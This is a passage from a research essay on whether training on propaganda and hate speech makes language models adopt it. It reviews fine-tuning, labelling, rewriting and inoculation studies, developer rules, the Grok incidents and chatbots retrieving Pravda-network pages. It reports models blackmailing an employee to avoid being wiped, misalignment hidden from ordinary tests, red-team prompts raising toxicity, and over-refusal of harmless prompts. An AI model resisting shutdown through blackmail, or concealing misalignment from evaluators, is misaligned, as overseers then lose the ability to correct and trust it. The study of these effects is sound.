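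where the changes are in how well the model compresses each set. Ji and colleagues compare the two sets to a stiff and a weak spring joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the weak spring stretches most. For Olmo 3, the ratio of the two sizes is about 130, so a disturbance should damage the lessons of post-training far more than those of pretraining.

The theorem treats all the data as one pool, but real training happens in order. The data a model trains on last can affect it much more than that data's share of the total would suggest. For example, Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment by training on a small number of answers containing secure code.

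In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of each model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Going back to an earlier version was easier, with lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though some of the gaps were tiny. The two directions also use different texts as targets, so part of the difference could arise because the earlier versions' outputs are easier to predict.

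In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower after training on the unsafe answers or negative reviews. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

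These results show that a small amount of training on unsafe examples can undo a lot of safety training. They are weaker evidence that the model returns to what pretraining taught, because a model that gives unsafe answers after training on 2,000 unsafe examples may have learned to do so from those examples. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test models after further training that has nothing to do with safety.

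*Alignment Pretraining* includes such a test. The researchers trained their finished models further on 1.86 million conversations (about 730 million tokens) of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models mostly kept their post-training rate of bad choices and did not drift back towards their base versions. This suggests that if an assistant's pretraining included the ministry's leaflets, ordinary retraining for a new job won't automatically bring back their influence.

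When the researchers instead fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them developed emergent misalignment, including the one pretrained on good examples. None of the four kinds of pretraining data gave consistent protection.

### When later examples conflict with earlier lessons

Other experiments have found that later training can easily erase what a model learns from documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested concern for animal welfare, a value that has little to do with AI safety. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate this concern with competent, helpful AI systems. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated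 instruction training.

This looks like the opposite of the result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the good behaviour lasted through far more unrelated training. The amount of text may explain the difference. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents came to about 5 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of the smaller amount used in the other study. If so, propaganda that appears in thousands of forms in the pretraining data would be harder to remove than a single campaign with a few thousand leaflets.

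How long a preference lasts may also depend on its subject. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that acquired preferences for cheese and for America through character training, a form of post-training. After reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, the preference for cheese remained at 90% or higher, while the preference for America ended between 19% and 89%, depending on the set-up. Perhaps later training tends to pull a model towards neutrality on political subjects but does not affect a preference for cheese. If so, a bias against a religious minority might also fade, at least where the question is openly political.

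In one experiment, the documents a model had trained on earlier determined which motive it followed when its fine-tuning examples fit more than one. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents. Half described a fairness charter or clerks who follow it, and half were ordinary text. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

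Next, Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, so that they favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. The share of charter decisions fell from 90% to 13%. The reverse change cut the profit-seeking model's share of cheapest choices from 92% to 46%. This pattern held across model sizes and amounts of text. The researchers used an invented world and mostly a single training run for each condition, and they note that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

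Later training can therefore override earlier lessons very easily when it includes examples of the same kind of decision. It works much less well on matters that the examples leave out. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The model learned those five well without any documents about the charter. On the other two, it complied 19% of the time without training on the documents and only 53% with it. Attempts to combine the two stages more cleverly have not yet given reliable results either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used midtraining to limit what a 120-billion-parameter model later learned from bad examples, but the method didn't work robustly at other sizes and was no better than inoculation prompting.

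Given these results, if pretraining on the ministry's leaflets has left a model inclined to blame the minority, a few hundred well-chosen examples of fair rationing might correct it. But a few hundred carelessly chosen examples, such as a ministry's old case files, could also undo a model's sound habits.

The damage could also be hard to notice. In conversation, the model trained with the 164 conflicting examples still endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without them. In the experiments with reasoning, Baines and colleagues saw models quote the charter word for word and then choose the cheaper crew. An assistant damaged in the same way could give the pupil a fair answer and still write discriminatory rationing rules for the official.

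## Whether labels and reasons in the training data prevent adoption

A developer who keeps hateful text in the training data can change how it is presented. The annotated edition of *Mein Kampf* does this for human readers by printing historians' objections beside Hitler's sentences. For a model, the developer could put a warning label on the ministry's leaflet, rewrite it with an explanation, or put an instruction before it that accounts for its contents. Researchers have tried versions of all three, but most measured toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which are only indirect signs of adoption.

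### Toxicity labels on documents

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia labelled toxic text instead of removing it. They split their training data into 2,000-token samples and used Perspective API to score each one for toxicity. About 4% scored 0.5 or higher, and most of these were given a short opening label such as "This is a toxic post". Most samples that scored below 0.1 were given a similar label describing the text as non-toxic or respectable. About 65% of the data had no label.

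The researchers then repeated the test from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of each prompt. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 is toxic. For the filtered models, they replaced the toxic samples with non-toxic ones.

| Parameters | Ordinary | Filtered | Labelled, plain prompt | Labelled, prompt opens with the non-toxic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
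| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The labelled models trained on all the toxic text, yet they were far less toxic than the filtered models when the prompt began with the non-toxic label. The labels taught the models to tell toxic and non-toxic text apart, but with a plain prompt the models were only slightly less toxic than ordinary ones.

One would expect this from a predictor that averages over the possible voices behind a text. A non-toxic label in the prompt rules out nearly all the toxic voices. Without it, the model's predictions depend on the text alone, and the result is about the same as training without labels. A company that controls the prompt can always include the label. Anyone else who has the weights can omit it or, as Prabhumoye and colleagues point out, use the toxic label to generate toxic text.

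Labels also work less well when the classifier misses hateful documents. Suppose that a tenth of the documents with a certain opening are hateful, and that 60% of these go on to accuse the minority, compared with 1% of the rest (the numbers are invented). If the model is prompted with that opening and no label, the probability of an accusation is about 7%. Adding a non-toxic label lowers it to 1% if the classifier is perfect. If the classifier misses half of the hateful documents because they are as courteous as the ministry's leaflet, the label lowers it only to about 4%, because the model has learned that text labelled non-toxic sometimes accuses the minority.

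Labelling should at least preserve a model's ability to detect abuse, which filtering can weaken, but the evidence for this is thin. On four tests of detecting offensive language, the 8.3-billion-parameter models averaged 54.7 when trained on ordinary data, 61.0 on filtered data and 61.7 on labelled data, where 50 is chance. So replacing toxic samples with harmless ones did not make detection worse. When the researchers removed toxic documents from a small model's data without replacing them, detection fell by 8%. Some of the loss that Longpre and colleagues measured after filtering may therefore come from having less text, though these scores are too close to chance to be sure.

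### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled single sentences. An automatic classifier scored every sentence in 3.32 billion tokens for toxicity, and the researchers put one of two markers, meaning good or bad, in front of each. They call this conditional training. A model with 124 million parameters learned to predict the markers and the sentences together, by maximising

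sum over sentences of log p(marker, sentence | everything before)

The model still trains on every bad sentence and is still rewarded for predicting it well. To get clean text, the researchers started each output with the good marker. The model's average toxicity score was then 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model, and it did about as well as the ordinary model on tests of language understanding. The researchers don't report how it behaved without the marker, which would better test its default behaviour.

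One alternative they tried does train a model against a text. For tokens in bad sentences, it replaces log p(token) in the formula with

α × log(1 − p(token))

where α sets the strength of the effect. Training then makes those tokens less probable, which ordinary pretraining never does to the text in front of it. In the toxicity experiments, this model resisted hostile prompts better than any other. It also became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, presumably because toxic sentences consist largely of ordinary words. If training pushes down every word of the leaflet, it also pushes down "flour" and "winter".

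Conditional training made attacks harder but did not stop them. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts meant to provoke offensive replies, then used the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the model trained with markers was still much less toxic than the ordinary model, but its toxicity score kept rising, with no clear sign of levelling off.

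When the researchers trained a model without markers on the first 50% or 90% of the data and added markers only for the rest, it ended up more toxic than a model trained with markers from the start. The model with late markers was also trained on fewer labelled sentences, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of starting early and having more labels.

A model can sometimes infer a label that nobody wrote. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment with two invented news outlets, models mostly recalled the version from the outlet that other documents agreed with. A ministry's letterhead could likewise become a "bad" marker if the collection often contradicts what follows it. But the experiment only tested which version the models recalled, and an assistant could correctly recall that deliveries had fallen and still draft extra inspections for the minority's households.

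### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the reasons that labels leave out by rewriting harmful web pages. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite those scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts and other educational formats that explain what is wrong or sensitive. They turned pages scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which somebody makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with an explanation, and then turned these conversations into moral education articles.

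They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures and gave them all the same post-training, which included training to refuse harmful requests. Every model then refused nearly all such requests, but the models differed after further training on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training.

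| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training only on safe pages didn't help, and may have hurt. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material can't learn how to respond to it, which is consistent with the 4chan experiments. Rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, although the paper says moral education brought the largest gain. The three kinds of text were added in a fixed order, so each might have had a different effect alone. The refusals are also close to what the test measures.

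The researchers also tried a marker for potentially unsafe content, which they inserted at about 5% of the positions in unsafe passages. When pretraining included the marker along with the other measures, the rate after the mathematics training was about 8%. When they introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. Like conditional training, the marker helps the developer control what the model writes, because a search procedure can discard the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker during generation.

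All this makes a model harder to misuse, but it doesn't test whether commentary makes hateful text safe to learn from. In the experiments with rewritten pages, the new version replaces the original, so the model reads something like a school lesson about a propaganda leaflet but never the leaflet itself. The annotated *Mein Kampf*, by contrast, keeps all of Hitler's text alongside the commentary.

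Rewriting can also lose information. One original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees. The paper's excerpt from this conversation explains that racism was involved but omits the place, the year and the souvenirs. The postcards' popularity best shows how ordinary people took part, and a model needs details like that to recognise the same enthusiasm elsewhere.

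### Inoculation prompting

The methods so far apply to pretraining documents. In post-training, the bad text is in the assistant's own answers, where it should be much stronger evidence of what the assistant is like. Inoculation prompting tries to weaken that evidence by adding an instruction to the prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. It has little in common with psychological inoculation, which gives people a refutation in advance.

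Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show the method in a harmless case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English if the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but did not use capitals.

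Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. This fits how updates shrink when the model already expects the text. If the instruction raises the probability of an answer beginning in Spanish from, say, 0.01 to 0.95, the push towards Spanish falls to about a twentieth of its previous size. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so on this account the model should learn them as well as it would without the instruction. GPT-4.1 learned them less well, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, didn't have this problem.

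They then studied emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave far fewer malicious answers to unrelated questions if the training examples began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The same sentence worked for two other datasets, one about cheating on tasks and one about odd artistic tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. A control prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors did not have this effect.

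The meaning of the instruction appears to matter, and a further experiment shows that a model can learn this meaning in training. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the plain instruction to speak Spanish, though "You are Alice" worked less well than the instruction to write in capitals. This gives some support to the argument from understanding, because an instruction can account for a text only if the model knows what the instruction implies. Similarly, a model that has learned how ministries write might learn little else from another leaflet under a ministry's letterhead. This is an extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

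The inoculated models kept writing insecure code, even without the instruction. This fit the study's aim, which was to keep the narrow skill and prevent the general malice. But if a developer trained an assistant on answers that repeat the ministry's accusation, each after an instruction to be malicious, the assistant might stay pleasant on every other subject and still tell the pupil that the minority hoarded the flour.

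### Bad behaviour that survives out of sight

Tan and colleagues also found that other prompts could bring inoculated behaviour back fairly easily, including one that mentions writing code but doesn't ask for malice. This surprised them, and they have no full explanation for it. Their inoculated models also gave misaligned answers without any such prompt, though rarely.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general finding by Dubiński and colleagues. Inoculation prompting, mixing in harmless data, and training on harmless data afterwards all hid emergent misalignment from ordinary tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training examples. If a developer put a museum curator's request before every piece of propaganda in post-training, the assistant might look fair until a user wrote like a curator.

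Villegas-Suarez and colleagues studied a related effect of framing. They chose 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome to a false one, and created two sets of questions and answers for each. For the first set, they told the model that wrote the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave it a description of a coherent world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They then removed these instructions and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the questions and answers alone.

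For 11 of the 12 events, the first set made the model more broadly misaligned than the second. Within the first set, misalignment was highest where a probe of the model's internal activity indicated that it still represented the true outcome as true. The correlation was 0.96 on one collection of test questions and 0.77 on another. The researchers suggest that the misalignment comes from the conflict between what the model outputs and what it represents as true. The correlation doesn't prove this, and one event, involving Pluto, didn't fit.

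If they are right, an assistant trained to repeat the ministry's story may come to believe it, in which case it has adopted the propaganda but can seem well behaved on other subjects. Or it may still represent the story as a lie and become more dishonest in general because it has learned to tell one, so understanding that the story is false makes the side effects worse. Screening would probably give little warning. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of the false datasets, and a method based on the model's internal activity detected the falsehood but not which framing would do more damage.

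Both results concern text that the assistant itself produces in training, so they don't show that the leaflet would have either effect as one document among billions in pretraining.

### Right actions and right reasons

Anthropic has compared training on examples of good behaviour with training on the reasons for it in much more detail. In a 2025 case study, it had found that models from across the industry sometimes took drastic action in invented ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, an assistant that handles a company's email has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

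*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime). The researchers fine-tuned the model on different sets of example conversations.

| Training examples | Size | Unethical choices |
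|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action only | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the first two sets of examples, the assistant never took the unethical option. To get the reasons, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction while generating the answers, for instance to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed it before training. With the instruction, the assistant usually discussed its values instead of ignoring the temptation, as it often had without it. The reasons were explanations in the visible answer, since the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. Cutting all the datasets to 8,000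 conversations gave similar results, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

The advice set is the most interesting because it differs so much from the test. In the test, the AI is tempted while acting on its own with software tools, whereas in the advice set a user is tempted and the AI only talks. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wants automated defences to act without human approval in more cases. The assistant discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

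The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing this set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's long description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, so conversations about dilemmas do little by themselves to reduce it. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, most obviously by giving better reasons.

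The advice set also did better than the sets of similar dilemmas on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, in situations far from its training. A good score after training on dilemmas like those in the test can therefore hide a problem, as inoculation can.

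### The constitution, the stories and science fiction

The researchers also trained models on documents before post-training, as *Alignment Pretraining* did with its stories about good AI. Some of the documents are blog posts, academic papers and similar texts that discuss the constitution. Others are stories in which AI systems behave admirably and the narrator describes what they are thinking. None of the stories targets blackmail, but training on a large set of both kinds of document lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

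Kutasov and colleagues wrote roughly 12,000 stories to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure why the stories work, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have done as well.

They attribute the original blackmail to expectations about AI that the model learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools, so the model had no relevant training to draw on when it had to handle a company's email on its own. They suggest that it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

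Several findings support the first part of this explanation. Better safety examples reduced the bad behaviour, and so did documents that changed expectations about AI, without any change to the later training. Reinforcement learning improved behaviour, which counts against the idea that it had accidentally rewarded blackmail. In one test, the model misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

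The part about science fiction is an inference, because the researchers didn't remove science fiction from the pretraining data to see whether the blackmail stopped. Adding good stories would probably help whether the bad expectations came from novels, news reports about AI risk or crime fiction about people. *Alignment Pretraining* did remove text about AI, and its base models made better choices, but it removed all such text, not just fiction. The source of the expectations matters for propaganda. The leaflet is no great concern if models act out plots about machines, since it doesn't mention any. But if models fall back on what people tend to do in a similar position, a model asked by an official for rationing rules could draw on centuries of discriminatory paperwork.

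### What reasons have not been tested against

In Anthropic's tests of its own models, training on good answers with reasons generalised better than training on good answers alone. Kutasov and colleagues say that other developers may not get the same results. Still, the difference between 15% and 3% is large, and the success of the advice set makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation.

These experiments do not show that a model given reasons can safely absorb hateful text, because the training sets contain nothing comparable to the leaflet. Anthropic deliberately kept bad examples out. Its instructions for generating the documents forbid any scene in which Claude or another real AI model acts against the constitution, because a model "could learn that this is how they behave". Anthropic evidently didn't trust a surrounding explanation to prevent that.

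One finding suggests a limit to what explanations achieve. After training on the constitution documents, models gave somewhat different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?". They had learned about a character without fully adopting it. Anthropic considers this a shortcoming, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. It is mildly reassuring about the leaflet, because a model that can study the constitution at length without fully adopting its character may adopt a ministry's views no more fully. But the same would apply to the rebuttals, so a model could learn exactly why historians condemn scapegoating without coming to condemn it itself.

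In the missing experiment, a developer would pretrain four models on the same collection, varying only the leaflet and thousands of texts like it. These would be left plain for the first model, labelled for the second, printed with a historian's notes for the third, and replaced by a lesson for the fourth. All four would get the same post-training, with nothing about rationing. The developer would then give each one the official's request for draft rules, in a prompt with no label, notes or mention of the ministry. If the third model wrote fairer rules than the first, the notes would have done for a model roughly what the editors of *Mein Kampf* hoped to do for people. Comparing the third model with the fourth would show whether keeping the original text did any harm.

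## How deployed models handle propaganda and hate speech

Deployed assistants have already trained on a large part of the written record, so outsiders can only study the finished product. What an assistant writes also depends on the instructions its company puts before each conversation, the documents users paste in and, for many assistants, web searches. If a chatbot repeats a government ministry's accusation, the cause could be its weights, its instructions or a web page it found.

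### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) forbids the assistant to produce slurs, insults or dehumanising language about protected groups, such as religious or ethnic ones. The assistant may still refer to hateful content or depict it objectively for critical, analytical or educational purposes, as long as it doesn't endorse or legitimise that content. This rule applies the distinction between using an expression and mentioning it.

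The document illustrates the rule with a user who asks for an example of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. In the approved answer, the assistant quotes one line from an antisemitic leaflet of the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. In the rejected answer, the assistant quotes the same line and adds only that it was common at the time. The assistant therefore has to supply some criticism itself, in addition to a date and a source.

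A separate rule covers extremist movements that promote violence. If someone asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS, the assistant should refuse to write it but can explain how such pamphlets tend to work, for example by promising belonging and pushing for quick action. Writing the pamphlet with a disclaimer at the top still violates the rule.

Both rules have OpenAI's highest level of authority, "root", so neither users nor companies that build products on the model can switch them off. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry mentions a change to the rules on hate, but both mention small edits without listing them all. The August revision clarifies how assistants should handle false premises, which would matter if the pupil asked why the minority had hoarded the flour.

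OpenAI doesn't forbid propaganda as such. The assistant may write a persuasive speech for an election candidate, and political content for a broad audience is generally acceptable. However, the assistant may not write material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, such as posts that play on the economic worries of young Britons. Plenty of permitted campaign writing would count as propaganda under Jowett and O'Donnell's definition. The ministry's leaflet breaks the rules mainly because it blames the shortage on the minority. A leaflet with the same structure that blamed the previous government could well be allowed.

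Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith give a reason that resembles the persona account. They believe that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's picture of itself. If a model learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the user, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. Training a model to refuse whenever a slur appears could presumably have the same effect.

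Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to judge its answer by imagining a thoughtful senior employee reading it. This person would be unhappy to see highly discriminatory jokes or a hurtful impersonation of a controversial figure. They would also dislike answers that lecture the user, refuse to engage with fiction, or treat a request as harmful because of its "superficial features". A classifier makes this last mistake when it flags a historian for quoting a leaflet.

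### One leaflet, four requests

Four people paste the ministry's leaflet about the bread shortage into a conversation. One is a teacher who wants it explained for a lesson, which both companies' rules clearly allow. A good answer would point out that the true figure for flour deliveries makes the false story about the warehouse more believable, and that the request to watch well-fed neighbours recruits readers as informers. It could quote the accusation where necessary. The rules depend on the model being able to do this, but models are less reliable at recognising hostility when it is polite.

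The second person, an archivist, wants a full translation. OpenAI makes an exception for transforming text that a user supplies, which includes translating, summarising and classifying it. It reasons that a translation adds little danger when the user already has the text, and that moderators need such help. But the exception covers only what OpenAI calls restricted or sensitive content, and its named examples of sensitive content are erotica and gore. It is debatable whether a hateful leaflet qualifies. If it doesn't, the assistant would have to rely on the allowance for analytical and educational work, and a careful assistant might add a line identifying the document. It shouldn't soften the accusation, because the archivist needs to know what the ministry printed.

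A novelist who wants an imitation is a harder case. A complete new leaflet would work just as well outside the novel. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore lists artistic contexts as acceptable, whereas its rule on hate lists critical, analytical and educational ones. Askell and Carlsmith count refusing fiction as a fault and let companies enable violent scenes in fiction, but they want the model to be careful if the text would incite or promote violence. An assistant following either document could probably write a scene in which a baker reads parts of the leaflet aloud while his customers look at one another. This would show the reader what the leaflet does without producing a polished version that anyone could print.

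The fourth person wants the leaflet updated with this winter's figures and the names of local streets, ready to distribute. An assistant should refuse under OpenAI's rule on hate, and the exception for transforming text also forbids adding new disallowed material. But if the user asks only for better grammar, without saying why, the exception explicitly covers the request, and OpenAI tells the assistant to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. The assistant could therefore help the distributor because the request looks like the archivist's. The argument that the user already has the text is also weaker for propaganda than for most dangerous information, because better prose may make a leaflet more persuasive, while correcting the spelling in a drug recipe doesn't make the drug stronger.

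None of these requests tests whether the assistant has adopted the leaflet's views, but the official's request for rationing rules does. The closest example in OpenAI's document is a user who wants a flatmate advertisement that excludes white people. The assistant should write the advertisement without the exclusion. That user asks for discrimination openly and the assistant only has to decline that part, whereas the official asks for nothing improper, so the assistant would have to notice the discrimination in its own draft.

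### How far models follow the rules

A model may not always follow its developer's published rules. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec is partly a target and that OpenAI's models don't yet follow it perfectly.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured the gap with 596 short conversations that test 225 separate clauses. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own reasoning models, graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer complied if the median was 6 or 7. Overall compliance was:

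| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The later models score higher, although Guo and Wolfe note that some of the increase is expected because the rules changed after the older models were trained. The differences among the newest models mean little, because a gap of two percentage points is about 12 conversations and the model with the highest score was also the grader.

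The test isn't much of a guide to hate speech. It has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and they are everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model. The overall figure also counts a model as breaking the rules both when it is too compliant, as in writing the distributor's leaflet, and when it is too cautious, as in refusing the archivist's translation. An evaluation on propaganda would ideally report these two rates separately.

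*SpecEval* (2025) similarly tested models from several developers against their developers' published guidelines and also found significant gaps.

Excessive refusal is a long-standing problem. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, including questions about historical atrocities. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with its default system prompt, and considerably fewer without it. The model's knowledge of history was the same in both conditions, so the extra refusals came from the system prompt. Llama 2 is now very old, so its refusal rate can't be taken as typical of current assistants.

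Companies can also use a separate classifier to check what goes into and comes out of the assistant. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* defines hate for one such classifier as content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on characteristics such as race, religion or caste. Hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment instead. If a classifier like this blocks a leaflet, we learn nothing about how the model itself would have responded to it.

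### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began answering posts on unrelated subjects with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies, and promised to publish Grok's prompts and review changes to them more strictly.

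In a second, worse episode on 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line after the posts drew attention.

In its apology on 12 July, xAI said that an update to the code around the bot had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to match the tone and context of the post it was replying to. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts, and the underlying language model was not the cause.

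xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model. Still, the sudden start and end of the behaviour fit a change of instructions better than a change of weights. It also differs from what many people supposed about Tay, because Grok didn't need to learn anything lasting from users to echo them.

But the instructions explain only part of Grok's behaviour. The May instruction concerned a specific political topic, so Grok's replies show little more than that it followed the instruction. The instructions that xAI listed in July called for bluntness and an engaging tone, but none called for praise of Hitler. That praise must have come either from the posts in the thread or from what the model had learned in training about how people talk when they boast of offending others.

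A model that weighs the possible voices behind a text would behave in this way. If the two cues are independent given the voice, they multiply the odds of a hateful one:

odds after = odds before × ratio for the instruction × ratio for the thread

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hateful voice starts with a probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that an instruction to offend people is 100 times as likely to come before hateful writing as before other writing, and that a bigoted thread is 20 times as likely to come before it. The instruction alone raises the probability to about 9%, and the instruction and thread together raise it to about 67%. Neither cue is a request for hatred, and a test with only one of them could easily miss the danger.

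On this account, the instructions selected a voice that the model had learned in pretraining and that post-training had not suppressed firmly enough. Testing several models with the same instructions and the same threads would show how much depends on training. Under OpenAI's rules, no instruction from a company building on its models can unlock hateful content. But whether a model follows this rule when the instruction only asks for an edgy tone depends on its training.

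Grok evidently didn't praise Hitler by default, so training on whatever hateful text its data contained had not simply made it adopt Nazi views. But the July episode showed that its better behaviour depended on a few sentences in the prompt. This suggests that Grok had not really rejected Nazism either, because a person who had wouldn't start praising Hitler when an employer asked for livelier conversation.

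### Propaganda found by searching

Propaganda is usually not labelled as such. When an assistant searches the web, it may put a propaganda page into its prompt and summarise it for a user who never sees the original. The assistant is reading the page in its prompt, not learning from it in training, so the company that runs the assistant can fix the problem by changing which pages it retrieves.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people seem to visit them, so some researchers suspect they are aimed at search engines and AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, asking about each claim in three ways. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of the 450 answers, and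 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles.

The links show that those answers involved retrieval. When an answer repeats a claim without a link, it is harder to tell whether the chatbot found the claim in a search or learned it in training. Headlines about Russia "infecting" AI models blurred this difference.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) challenged the alarming interpretation. It tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to say that a claim was disputed. The paper attributes the references mainly to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. For example, if only one network has written about an invented incident in a small town, a search for that incident will find that network's articles.

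The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because NewsGuard started from claims that the network had promoted and used some prompts that were leading or openly malicious. Its 33% therefore describes performance on hard questions, and an ordinary user would meet the problem much less often. But a propagandist can create data voids on purpose by inventing incidents that newspapers have no reason to cover. For example, on the morning after the leaflet about the ministry's warehouse appears, it may be the only page on the web that mentions the warehouse.

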